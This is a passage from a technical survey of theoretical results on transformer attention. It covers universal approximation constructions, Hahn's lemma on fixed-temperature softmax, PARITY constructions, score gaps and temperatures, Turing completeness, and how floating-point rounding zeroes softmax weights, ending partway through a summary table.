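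The proof works backwards from the target weights, taking their logarithms to get an $n \times n$ table of desired scores, with 0 wherever the target weight is zero. It then factors the table into one long query vector and one long key vector per token. A random projection shortens both to $d/2$ entries, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (a standard result on such projections) ensures that this approximately preserves their dot products. Each token's input consists of its two shortened vectors side by side. The query matrix selects one half and the key matrix selects the other. Both matrices contain only zeros and ones, so they hold no information about the pattern.

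The selection therefore depends entirely on the inputs. In a trained transformer, a head's inputs come from earlier layers, and the theorem does not establish whether those layers could produce the required vectors. An older result by Bhojanapalli and colleagues covers the reverse case, where the inputs are fixed first and the matrices are chosen afterwards. Suitable matrices can then approximate any pattern of positive weights, but the keys need at least as many entries as there are tokens.

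In simulations with 512 to 3,072 tokens, the smallest sufficient $d$ did grow logarithmically and was far below the bound. For example, with 512 tokens, a single nonzero target weight per row, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.15$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1.41$, keys of 300 entries were enough, whereas the formula gives about 3,400. That exceeds the theorem's ceiling of $2n = 1{,}024$, so strictly the theorem doesn't apply at this length.

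The same example shows how weak "approximates a sparse pattern" can be. The tolerance $\varepsilon_1$ applies separately to each comparison between the favored token and one of the 511 others. If the scores came out exactly as intended, the favored token would score 3.3 points higher than each of the others but get only about 5 percent of the weight. To give it 90 percent, $\varepsilon_1$ would have to be about 1/4,600. Keeping it at 90 percent as the sequence grows requires shrinking $\varepsilon_1$ in proportion to $1/n$. Since the logarithm of $\varepsilon_1$ is squared in the formula, the sufficient dimension then grows as the cube of $\ln n$, which is still slow. It grows in proportion to $\ln n$ itself only if the favored tokens are allowed to lose most of the weight in long sequences.

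### Scaling up the scores until softmax picks a cell

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, prove universality for one attention head preceded by one linear layer, with no feed-forward network. Their construction has four steps:

1. Join the whole input sequence into one long vector $z$ and divide its domain into small cubes with centers $v_1, \dots, v_G$. The cubes are so small that the target function $f$ changes by less than the tolerance within any of them.
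2. Use the linear layer to lay out one column per cube, so that the head can compute the dot product of $z$ with every center.
3. Give cube $j$ the score $\lambda\,(v_j \cdot z - \tfrac12\lVert v_j\rVert^2)$, where $\lambda$ is a large number.
4. Store $f(v_j)$ as the value vector of cube $j$.

Apart from a term that all cubes share, the score in step 3 is $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z - v_j\rVert^2$, the exponent of the Gaussian kernel from the previous section at temperature $1/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, nearly all the weight therefore moves to the center nearest $z$, and the head returns the value of $f$ stored there.

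Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, the target is $f(z) = z^2$, and there are five cells. For $z = 0.43$ the correct output is 0.185, and the nearest center is 0.5.

| Scale $\lambda$ | Weight on 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.322 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.630 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.199 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

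At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the head selects the right cell, as in the proof, but it is less accurate than at $\lambda = 100$, where it mixes the stored values of two neighboring cells. The error of 0.065 does not undermine the proof, because a finer grid would shrink it. A finer grid also brings the scores of neighboring cells closer together. With cells of width $h$, the scores of the two nearest centers differ by at most $h^2/2$ for an input between the outermost centers, so halving the width requires multiplying $\lambda$ by four to keep the attention equally concentrated.

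The head here selects a cell of the input space, which doesn't correspond to any input token. A heat map of the attention weights would have one column per cell, and the bright column would identify the stored example that the whole sequence most resembles. The linear layer, which can mix positions freely, combines information from different tokens. A standard transformer has no such layer before its attention heads, so we can infer little from the proof about how an ordinary head would move information from "dog" to "barked".

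The construction is also enormous. With $P$ cells along each axis, $n$ tokens and $d$ numbers per token, there are $P^{dn}$ cells. Four tokens of four numbers each, with ten cells per axis, require $10^{16}$ cells. Liu and colleagues reduce this for functions with a limited rate of change when the inputs fill only a small part of the space. If $N$ small balls cover the inputs, a number of parameters proportional to $dnN$ suffices. They list the size as a limitation and add that gradient-based training may not find the required weights.

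To check their theory, they trained small networks with one attention head on three image datasets with increasing amounts of noise. They expected noise to make clean partitions harder to form, and the query and key matrices did get smaller as the noise increased. This fits the partition account but is indirect evidence. A head whose scores are less useful on noisy images would probably also have smaller matrices, and they didn't check whether the weights formed cells.

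### The error bound for interpolation selection

A related proof separates the error from softmax and the error from the grid. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, divide the range of the output instead of the domain of the input. Their building block is a linear function clamped to an interval $[a, b]$, a generalised form of the ReLU function that feed-forward networks commonly use. They place $p$ equally spaced values, called anchors, in the interval, and the head selects the anchor nearest to the correct output. The error is at most

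$$\underbrace{\max(|a|,|b|)\cdot O\!\left(e^{-\lambda g}\right)}_{\text{softmax}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{b-a}{p}}_{\text{grid}},$$

where $g$ is the score gap before scaling. Two layers of such heads, with linear transformations but no feed-forward network, can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded domain.

The two terms trade off against each other. The rule in effect picks the anchor that minimises the squared distance to the correct output, divided by the spacing between anchors. With these quantities as the scores, 100 anchors on $[0, 1]$ leave a gap of at most 0.01 when the correct output lies inside the interval. Even when the correct output falls exactly on an anchor, $\lambda$ must be about 530 to give that anchor 99 percent of the weight. Doubling the number of anchors roughly doubles the required $\lambda$.

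When the correct output lies halfway between two anchors, the gap is zero and the softmax term guarantees nothing. The two anchors still get equal weight, however, and the average is almost exactly right away from the ends of the interval. The bound counts all weight off the top anchor as error, even though weight on a close neighbor adds little error and can even reduce it.

### The cost of replacing hardmax with softmax

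In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) start with a transformer that uses hardmax and then calculate what changes when softmax replaces it. The transformer imitates a maxout network, in which each unit returns the largest of several linear functions of the input. With hardmax, three transformer layers reproduce one maxout layer exactly if each unit compares no more functions than there are tokens. ReLU networks are universal approximators and a special case of maxout networks, so the transformer is a universal approximator too.

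One attention layer in this construction adds up contributions from all the tokens. To do so, a head gives each of the $n$ tokens the same weight, $1/n$, and a later step multiplies the average by $n$ (in the paper, the value matrix includes this factor). Where a head has nothing to compute, it puts all its weight on an extra token whose value vector is zero, much like an attention sink. The scores depend only on position, and each is either 0 or 1. For such scores, swapping hardmax for softmax at scale $\lambda$ changes no weight by more than

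$$n\,e^{-\lambda}.$$

Suppose $m$ of the $n$ tokens have a score of 1 and the others have a score of 0. Hardmax gives each of the $m$ tokens a weight of $1/m$ and the others nothing. Softmax gives each of the others at most $e^{-\lambda}/m$, so the total weight that moves to them is at most $(n-m)e^{-\lambda}/m$. With 1,000 tokens, a scale of $\lambda = 11.5$ keeps this to about 0.01, which agrees with the gap formula in the previous section. If the two scores differ by $g$ instead of 1, $\lambda g$ replaces $\lambda$ in the bound.

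A later attention layer picks the largest of several computed numbers. These can be arbitrarily close together, so the exponential bound, which needs a minimum gap, does not help. Gu and colleagues instead prove that the softmax average of $n$ numbers, with the numbers themselves as scores, is within $n/(e\lambda)$ of the largest. A number that is $y$ below the largest gets a weight of at most $e^{-\lambda y}$, so it lowers the average by at most $y e^{-\lambda y}$. This product is largest at $y = 1/\lambda$, where it equals $1/(e\lambda)$, and adding up $n$ such terms gives the bound.

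The head can therefore return nearly the right maximum without selecting a single token. For the numbers 1.00 and 0.99 at $\lambda = 10$, softmax assigns weights of 0.52 and 0.48, and the output is 0.995. The output is close to the maximum because each token's value equals its score, so tokens with similar scores also have similar values. If the two tokens had similar scores but very different value vectors, the output would be far from both. For the full three-layer construction, the error at large enough $\lambda$ is at most a constant times $n^2/\lambda$, a bound that shrinks much more slowly than $e^{-\lambda}$.

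### One head without the hardmax limit

Kajitsuka and Sato need only one attention layer with one head, and they don't let the scale go to infinity. They choose the key, query and value matrices so that each token's value is proportional to its score. For scores $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the head's output is then proportional to

$$\mathrm{boltz}(a) = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},$$

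the average score under the softmax weights. This function is called the Boltzmann operator. The comparison of (−3, −1, 1, 3) with (−3, −2, 2, 3) above is an instance: every token contributes a little to the average, so changing any token can change the result.

The central lemma is that different lists of scores have different averages if all the different scores, within and across sequences, are more than $2\ln n + 3$ apart. The theorem built on it requires that no token occurs twice in a sequence and that different tokens have vectors a minimum distance apart. Under these conditions, the head's output plus the token's own vector is a contextual mapping. Three of the head's matrices have rank 1, so they reduce each token to a single number. Adding a feed-forward network before the head and another after it makes the transformer a universal approximator for permutation equivariant functions.

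The required spacing between scores prevents this head from blending many tokens in comparable amounts. For four tokens, the scores must be more than 5.8 apart. With scores of 18, 12, 6 and 0, the first token gets 99.75 percent of the weight. Lowering the last score from 0 to −6 changes the output by less than 0.0000003, and the code must reflect this difference. The weights look like those of a hardmax construction, but the information about the rest of the sequence is in the small remainder that a hardmax proof would treat as error.

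Real hardware would lose that information. Standard 32-bit numbers near 18 are about 0.000002 apart, so the two outputs would usually round to the same value. With 16 tokens, the lowest-scoring one would have a weight below $10^{-55}$. The proof is valid for exact real numbers and shows that other tokens can affect the computation even when the weights are nearly one-hot, but it isn't a plausible account of what trained heads do.

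The theorem also implies that one such layer, followed by a feed-forward network, can reproduce any consistent labelling of the tokens in $N$ sequences. Nearly all the parameters are in the feed-forward network. For 1,000 sequences of 10 tokens, with 16 numbers per token and a head of size 1, the four attention matrices contain 68 of the roughly 320,000 parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato tested this kind of head on a dataset for recognising names in text. A model with one layer reached 98.7 percent accuracy on its training data after 800 passes, and deeper models reached that accuracy faster. This confirms that a single layer can memorise a real dataset, but training accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the mechanism in the proof.

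### The same mapping with flat weights

An even simpler construction puts a feed-forward network before the head. Suppose the vocabulary is "old", "dog" and "barked", sequences have four tokens, and the feed-forward network turns the three words into the numbers 1, 5 and 25. A head that gives every token a weight of ¼ returns 8 for "old old dog barked" and 9 for "old dog dog barked". The base-5 digits of four times the average are the word counts, so sequences with different word counts always get different averages. Adding a small multiple of the average to each token's own number yields a contextual mapping, and a second feed-forward network can look up the output.

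This head gives every token the same score, so it favors none. Hardmax would give the same weights, since all the tokens tie. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because it concerns attention to the original token vectors. For larger vocabularies the numbers become huge, so this construction is no more practical than the others. But it covers the same permutation equivariant functions that Kajitsuka and Sato approximate with almost all the weight on one token.

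Universality therefore doesn't predict what a trained head's weights will look like. The same mapping can come from a network whose head selects a cell, encodes context in a tiny remainder, or has uniform weights. Concentrated weights in a trained model also don't show that its task required them. The feed-forward networks perform much of the computation in two of these constructions, and the linear layer does in the third, so the head's contribution can vary widely.

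### What the theorems hold fixed

The order in which a theorem fixes its quantities determines how much it promises. With $F_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$, the results of Liu and colleagues have the form

$$\forall n\ \ \forall D\ \ \forall f\ \ \forall \varepsilon > 0\ \ \exists\, \theta:\quad \sup_{z \in D} \lVert f(z) - F_\theta(z)\rVert \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $D$ is a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs and $f$ is continuous. For sparse patterns, the order is different. The length and the tolerances come first, then one pair of matrices, then any pattern within the limits, and only then an input that produces it.

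These results fix $n$ before choosing $\theta$, so each length can have its own network. The matrix sizes in Liu and colleagues' linear layer depend on $n$, so the layer can't accept a longer sequence. Gu and colleagues add at least one entry to every token's vector for each extra token. None of these results shows that a network that works on 1,000 tokens will work on 2,000.

The set $D$ is also fixed before the network is chosen, and the network may do anything outside it. Inside it, Kajitsuka and Sato measure error as an average over the domain, which allows large errors on a region of very small volume. Text has a finite vocabulary, so the possible inputs of a given length are a finite set of points, which has zero volume. A guarantee on the average error therefore doesn't limit the error on any actual text, although their memorisation result does cover finite sets. Requiring continuity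 doesn't restrict the mapping on such a set, because any assignment of outputs to texts extends to a continuous function. The theorem then means that a large enough network can store a table of texts and their outputs.

The existence claim sets no advance limit on how large "large enough" might be. For convex functions with a bounded rate of change, Gu and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to $p^{-2/(dn)}$, where $p$ is the number of linear pieces, $d$ is the length of each token's vector, and $n$ is the number of tokens. With four tokens of four numbers each, halving this bound takes 256 times as many pieces. None of these theorems addresses whether training can learn these mappings.

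In the selection proofs, $\theta$ includes the scale $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ can depend on the function and the tolerance. In a trained head with a fixed temperature, the factor of 1,000 in the five-cell example would have to come from larger query and key matrices or from longer input vectors.

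## When soft attention can imitate hard attention

The universality proofs choose new parameters for every input length, whereas a trained model uses one set for all lengths. Under that restriction, softmax attention faces a limit that Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Hahn's lemma, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, rests on four assumptions:

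- the heads use softmax at a fixed temperature;
- neither the number nor the values of the parameters depend on the input length $n$;
- every operation on a single token's vector is Lipschitz, so that a small change going in causes at most a proportionally small change coming out;
- the position embeddings, which tell the network where each token stands, stay within a fixed size.

Under these assumptions, replacing one input symbol changes the network's output at any other position by at most a constant divided by $n$.

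The proof begins with the scores. Bounded inputs and fixed matrices keep every score between $-A$ and $A$ for some number $A$, so no token's weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1} .$$

Replacing a token therefore changes a first-layer head's output at the other positions by order $1/n$. (The other tokens' weights also change, but only by a fraction of order $1/n$, because only one term in the softmax sum has changed.) The second layer receives one vector that may have changed a lot and $n-1$ vectors that have each changed by order $1/n$. Since the one that may have changed a lot again has a weight of order $1/n$, the weighted average also changes by order $1/n$. Repeating the argument for each layer increases the constant but not the order, because the number of layers is fixed.

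The constant can be large. With scores between −5 and 5, one token can get 96 percent of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but at most 2 percent among a million. Hahn stresses that the result is asymptotic. For any maximum length, some transformer works perfectly up to that length, but the number of layers or heads, or the size of the parameters, has to grow with the maximum.

With average-hard attention, one symbol can change the output by a fixed amount at every input length. But Hahn also proves that transformers with unique-hard attention can't compute PARITY. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits can restrict every head to a bounded number of positions. The output then depends on almost none of the remaining bits, although flipping any one of them should change the answer.

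### PARITY with a vanishing margin

Chiang and Cholak showed in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) that softmax attention can compute PARITY. Their transformer has two layers, uses nine-dimensional vectors, and reads its answer from an extra classification token at position 0. Let $n$ be the number of tokens, including the classification token, and $k$ the number of ones in the string.

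1. A head with equal weights averages the bits, which gives $k/n$. It also averages a marker on the classification token, which gives $1/n$.
2. Each position's vector contains $i/n$, where $i$ is the position. The feed-forward network compares this with $k/n$ and returns $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head gives odd positions a score of $c$ and even positions $-c$, and another head does the reverse. Subtracting the second head's average from the first's gives a positive number if $k$ is odd and a negative one if it is even.

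For even $n$, the result is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2} .$$

With 100 tokens and $c = 1$, each favored position gets a weight of 0.018 and every other position gets 0.002, so neither head selects a token in the ordinary sense. The number $s$ is ±0.00015, and the model assigns a probability of 0.50004 to the correct answer. Making attention harder would help little, since the margin rises only from $1.5/n^2$ to $2/n^2$ as $c$ grows without limit.

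The sign of $s$ is right at every length, but Yang and colleagues point out that its size matters when layers are composed. If the next layer has to copy one token when the parity is odd and another when it is even, it needs inputs that differ by a fixed amount. A feed-forward network that multiplies $s$ by 10,000 would provide this difference at 100 tokens, but at 1,000 tokens its output would be 100 times too small. Proofs with hard attention chain many such steps, so a softmax version can fail even if each step is correct on its own.

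A later construction, *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025), uses three layers and also puts the answer in the sign of the output. To recognise a string with no ones, it compares the average bit with $1/(2n)$, so its margin also shrinks as $n$ grows.

Training is unlikely to produce either construction. Chiang and Cholak varied the one parameter in their exact solution that computes $k/n$. The loss oscillated so rapidly around the correct value that even a small perturbation would make the solution hard for gradient descent to recover.

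### Four ways around the lemma

Yang and colleagues list four techniques in the literature that avoid the lemma, each by dropping one of its assumptions.

A temperature that falls as the input grows is the most direct. Take FIRST, the task of returning the first bit, and a head that gives the first token a score of 1 and the others 0. At a temperature of 1, the first token's weight is $e/(e+n-1)$, or 0.3 percent among 1,000 tokens. At a temperature of $1/\ln n$ it is $n/(2n-1)$, just over half at any length. A logarithmic factor is enough here because the score gap stays fixed. (Models trained with this scaling belong to the next section.)

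Position embeddings that grow with $n$ have the same effect. If each token's vector contains the number $n$, the query matrix can use it to multiply every score by $n$, which amounts to a temperature of $1/n$.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. In its original form it breaks the Lipschitz assumption, because it turns the vector $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$ with $d$ entries into $(\sqrt{d/2}, -\sqrt{d/2}, 0, \dots, 0)$ for every positive $s$, however small. Chiang and Cholak use this to make the loss on PARITY as low as desired at every length. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which restores the Lipschitz property. With the constant Chiang and Cholak used in training, $10^{-5}$, normalisation can amplify a signal by a factor of at most 316, unless a learned gain amplifies it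 further.

Rounding removes small errors before they reach the next layer, and its cost depends on how many values the network has to tell apart. For an approximate 0 or 1, two ReLU units are enough:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac34)$$

returns exactly 0 for inputs up to ¼ and exactly 1 for inputs from ¾ to 1 and beyond. Rounding to $p$ bits is much harder. A ReLU network with $\ell$ layers of $m$ units computes a function with at most $(2m)^\ell$ straight pieces, and the rounding function needs at least $2^p$. Twenty bits, enough to number a million positions, take at least 512 units in each of two layers. Since the number of bits has to grow with the length, no fixed network can do this for all lengths.

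### Attending to the previous token

Many constructions need a head that puts all its weight on the token just before the current one. Yang and colleagues build this from bounded position embeddings that contain $j/n$ and $(-1)^j$ for position $j$. One head scores position $j$ as

$$6\left(\tfrac12(-1)^{j+1} + \frac{j}{2n}\right)$$

with a causal mask and a temperature of $1/n$. The first term favors odd positions, and the second favors later ones. For a query at an even position, the best position is therefore the one just before it. A second head with the opposite sign serves queries at odd positions, and the feed-forward network uses the appropriate head's output at each position.

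In "The old dog barked", the query at "barked" is at position 4, so it uses the head that favors odd positions:

| Token | Parity term | Position term | Score | Score divided by ¼ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 15 | 0.0025 |
| old | −3 | 1.50 | −1.50 | −6 | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| dog | 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 21 | 0.9975 |
| barked | −3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ |

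After division by the temperature, the scores of two odd positions adjacent in the ranking always differ by 6, whatever the length. The weight on the previous token therefore never falls below 0.997. If that token's value is 0 or 1, as the answer to a question such as "is this token a noun?", the head returns it with an error far below ¼, and the two ReLU units remove this error before the next step.

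This head needs the falling temperature. At a fixed temperature of 1 and a length of 1,000, the position term separates neighboring odd positions by only 0.006 points. Near the end of the text, the previous token would get about 0.6 percent of the weight, and the head would return something close to an average over hundreds of tokens. When a model generates text, the final length isn't known in advance, so Yang and colleagues also give a version that depends only on the current position $i$. It replaces $j/n$ with a tie-breaking term based on $1/j$. Neighboring values of $1/j$ are so close together that the temperature has to fall as $1/i^2$.

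Trained models can learn similar heads differently. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on a task where each number sets how many positions to jump back. The model used rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. In their theoretical construction, all keys start out pointing in the same direction, and each number's query is angled so that the rotation aligns it with the key that many positions back. In the first layers of the trained model, heads attended to the token the stated number of positions back, and one head's queries and keys formed a similar pattern.

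The theorem fixes a maximum length before it chooses the parameters. A short calculation suggests why this kind of head needs a limit. If one full turn covers $n$ positions, the scores of the best distance and its neighbor differ by the product of the lengths of the query and key vectors, multiplied by $1-\cos(2\pi/n)$, or about $20/n^2$. Doubling $n$ therefore requires quadrupling this product to keep the attention equally concentrated. The model trained to follow matching letters, a task that needs no fixed distances, worked on substantially longer inputs.

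### How the gap sets the temperature

Could one lower the temperature in any hard-attention transformer and get a softmax version with the same parameters? For each single input, yes, because softmax approaches average-hard attention as the temperature goes to zero. Yang and colleagues suspect that many researchers rely on this argument, but it doesn't say how low the temperature must go. Their theorem does, for a transformer with gap $\gamma(n)$. This means that on every input of length $n$, any score below the maximum is lower by at least $\gamma(n)$. A temperature $\tau$ with

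$$\frac{1}{\tau(n)} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma(n)}\,\ln\frac{n\,x(n)}{\gamma(n)}\right)$$

is then low enough, where $x(n)$ is the largest entry in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). The softmax version's output differs from the original by at most an error that shrinks as any chosen power of $1/n$.

The proof follows the error through the layers. If the inputs to a layer are off by at most $\varepsilon$, its outputs are off by at most

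$$K\,x\left(n\,e^{-\gamma/\tau} + \frac{x}{\tau}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

for some constant $K$. The first term is the new error from using softmax instead of hard attention, and it falls exponentially as the temperature drops. The second is the error from earlier layers, and a lower temperature makes it worse, since sharper attention also magnifies mistakes in the scores. The theorem works because the first term shrinks so quickly that it can absorb the amplification in a fixed number of layers. The constants still grow exponentially with depth.

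Published hard-attention constructions often have small gaps. A construction for remembering the last value written to a one-bit memory has a gap of $1/n$. Another, for following a chain of several lookups, has a gap of order $1/n^2$, and the general method that covers balanced brackets of several types guarantees only order $1/n^3$. For $n = 1{,}000$ tokens, a gap of $1/n^3$ is one billionth. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 60 billionths apart, so scores of 1 and 0.999999999 would round to the same number, and no temperature could separate them afterwards. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, so it is a poor guide to what hardware could do with these constructions.

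### Larger gaps from wider and deeper models

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid tiny gaps by writing each position in binary, with one vector entry per bit. A fraction such as $i/n$ would put neighboring positions closer together as $n$ grows. All activations in their hard-attention construction are −1, 0 or 1, so the dot products of queries and keys are whole numbers. After the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the key length, the gap is at least $1/\sqrt{d}$.

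For a gap of $\beta$ and $n$ tokens, softmax and hard attention differ by at most $2ne^{-\beta}$ in total weight. Multiplying both the query and key matrices by $c$ multiplies the gap by $c^2$. With 64-entry keys and a context of 131,072 tokens, the gap starts at ⅛ and must reach about 13.9 to guarantee a difference of at most ¼. Multiplying each matrix by about 10.5 achieves this. If the gap started at $1/n$, each matrix would have to be multiplied by about 1,350. An extra feed-forward network then maps every activation within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 back to the exact value. This also removes errors from rounding attention weights such as ⅓, which has no exact binary form.

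The construction needs a larger model, with depth and width proportional to the logarithm of the maximum context length. It uses chain of thought, or intermediate text, to simulate a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). The model writes one token for each of the machine's steps and regularly records the machine's position on its tape. To read a cell, it finds the last token that wrote to that cell with a binary search that takes one layer per bit of the position. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

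In this construction, all tokens that tie for the top score have the same value vector. A head that selected any single one of them would return the same output, so selecting one token per query is enough to simulate any Turing machine within the model's size limits.

In the Sudoku experiments mentioned earlier, increasing the model's size helped but increasing its precision did not. A six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did poorly long before it reached that length, and adding two layers fixed the problem. This supports the construction only weakly, because extra layers can help for many reasons. The tests measured accuracy, so they also don't show whether the trained heads separated their scores as in the proof.

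A 12-layer model that regularly replaced its working with a short summary did far better on long problems. Its training solutions had at most 4,096 tokens of working, yet it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take one to nine million tokens. The summaries kept its context short, so its attention heads never had to find a token among millions.

### Padding and exact equivalence

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) compares softmax and average-hard attention in transformers that receive filler tokens after the input. The number of filler tokens can be any fixed power of the input length, which lets the network do more computation in parallel. With this padding, neither the type of attention nor the transformer's width affects what it can compute, provided that each token's vector has enough bits to identify its position.

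What these transformers can compute depends on their precision and depth. With a constant number of layers and a constant number of bits per number, they compute exactly what shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can. If the number of bits grows as the logarithm of the input length, they match shallow circuits that also have threshold gates, which check whether more than a given number of inputs are on. PARITY is a standard example of a function that shallow circuits can compute only with threshold gates.

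Softmax can reproduce average-hard attention exactly at logarithmic precision, according to a lemma in this work. Numbers with a fixed number of binary places have a smallest positive value, so scores that differ at all differ by at least that much. At a low enough temperature, the weights of lower-scoring tokens then round to zero. The temperature has to depend on the sequence length, as do other parameters, but a simple program with very little memory must be able to compute them. Svete and colleagues leave open whether softmax transformers with one set of parameters for all lengths can do the same, though they think focusing on single positions probably requires some dependence on length.

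### Turing completeness by counting

A model is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough steps. Earlier proofs that transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete used hard attention, mainly to work out where the machine is on its tape. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved this for softmax attention, with one set of parameters for all lengths, by replacing selection with counting.

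A transformer can simulate a counter machine, a simple computer whose memory is a few whole numbers that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. The transformer writes one token for each step, so a counter's value is the total of the increases and decreases recorded in the text so far. An attention head with equal weights can average these records, which gives the counter's value divided by the number of tokens. The sign of this average shows whether the counter is positive, zero or negative, which is all the machine needs to choose its next step.

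As in PARITY, the margin vanishes as the text grows, because the average for a counter at 1 gets closer to the average for a counter at 0. Jiang and colleagues handle this by allowing step functions in the feed-forward network, which jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold and so are not Lipschitz. They also multiply all scores by $\ln n$. A ReLU network can approximate the step function as closely as desired at any fixed length, but no single ReLU network can do so for every length.

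Counting letters is enough if the input repeats a single letter, or if its letters come in blocks in a fixed order. It isn't enough for arbitrary strings, because "ab" and "ba" have the same counts, and the basic version of the transformer can't recognise palindromes. Adding a bonus to the scores of certain pairs of positions lets the transformer turn the whole string into a number, which extends the result to every language a Turing machine can recognise.

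According to Brösamle and Eckstein, simulating $t$ steps of a Turing machine takes a number of tokens exponential in $t$, and the number of bits of precision grows in proportion to $t$. The simulation needs so many tokens because a counter machine stores the contents of a tape as one number, which can be exponentially large in the length of the tape, and each step changes that number only by a fixed amount. If each extra Turing machine step doubled the number of tokens, 40 steps would take about a trillion.

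Jiang and colleagues give a guarantee about learning, which most expressivity results lack. An idealised procedure that prefers simple transformers will find one that is correct at every length if it is given all inputs up to some finite length. Real training uses gradient descent, which may not behave like this procedure, but in their experiments, on tasks such as recognising prime numbers, trained transformers did generalise to longer inputs.

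### Weights that round to zero

How small a softmax weight must be before it rounds to an exact 0 depends on the number format and the software. Most softmax software first subtracts the highest score from all the scores, so the top token's exponential is exactly 1 and the others are between 0 and 1. An exponential below half the smallest positive number in the format rounds to 0. For 32-bit numbers this happens when the score is more than $150 \ln 2 \approx 104$ points below the top, a figure that Zhou and Lu (2026) derive in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*. The same calculation for other formats gives:

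| Format | Smallest positive number | Distance below the top score at which the exponential rounds to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | $2^{-149}$ | 104.0 |
| bfloat16 | $2^{-133}$ | 92.9 |
| 16-bit half precision | $2^{-24}$ | 17.3 |

Some hardware replaces the smallest numbers with 0, which lowers the 32-bit figure to about 87. Software may also compute exponentials in 32 bits and convert only the finished weights to half precision. Any of those weights at or below $2^{-25}$ then becomes 0. If attention were spread evenly, each weight would reach this threshold at about 33.5 million tokens.

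An exact zero in a stored heat map can therefore depend on the number format. If two tokens' scores differ by 20, both have positive weights in 32-bit precision, but the lower weight becomes zero in half precision. The discarded weight is usually small. With 128,000 tokens, conversion to half precision can set at most 0.4 percent of a query's total weight to zero, though that share could still matter if the corresponding value vectors are long.

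A token can also drop out of a calculation while its stored weight is still positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than $2^{-24}$ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. If the software adds the top token's exponential first, any single token whose score is more than 16.6 below the top score has no effect on the sum. If it adds many tiny exponentials together first, their total may be large enough to change the sum.

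Zhou and Lu turn this rounding into a proof that softmax can equal hard attention bit for bit. If one token has the highest score and leads every other by at least 256 points, their softmax procedure returns exactly that token's value vector, regardless of the number of tokens. All the other exponentials are 0, so the weighted sum is the winner's value vector and the normalising sum is 1. Any gap safely above 104 would do, and they chose 256 because it is a power of two. The result depends on several conditions:

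- The software subtracts the highest score before it applies the exponential.
- The 32-bit exponential returns exactly 1 at 0 and exactly 0 at −256 and below.
- The software adds up both sums in 32-bit numbers, divides only once both are complete, and then converts the result once to the output format.
- Both formats can represent the winner's value vector exactly, as they can for vectors of zeros and ones.

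The lemma does not cover ties, or software that adds a small constant to the denominator or limits how far apart scores can be. Zhou and Lu make no claim about the fused attention routines that production systems use for speed. If the software divides scores by $\sqrt{d}$, the gap before the division has to be 256 times $\sqrt{d}$, or 2,048 for keys of 64 entries.

The proof uses the lemma to simulate Turing machines with a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly for each token. Each head gives a score of 256 to the token at one fixed distance and 0 to all others. The learned parameters and the number of bits stay the same for every input length, but the proof assumes that the input is already in the model's memory in a particular layout. It does not show that training would find such a model.

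A head needs a much smaller score gap to put nearly all its weight on one token than to put exactly all of it there. In exact arithmetic, a gap of 256 would keep 99 percent of the weight on the highest-scoring token until the context reached about $10^{109}$ tokens. Hahn's lemma would still hold, but its constant would be so large that the bound would be uninformative at any realistic length. For 128,000 tokens, a gap of 16.4 is enough for 99 percent, so a trained head could behave almost like hard attention at a gap far below the 32-bit threshold. Whether its scores spread even that far has to be measured, and the next section discusses this.

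When a single symbol can decide the answer, Hahn's lemma implies that a transformer meeting all its assumptions in exact arithmetic cannot keep a fixed margin at every input length. Each construction below therefore changes an assumption, relies on rounding, or has a margin that shrinks as the input grows. In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens.

| Construction | Score gap | Temperature | Precision | Size |
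|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY, Chiang and Cholak | No minimum, but the output margin shrinks as $1/n^2$ | Fixed | Exact real numbers | Two layers, vectors of nine entries |
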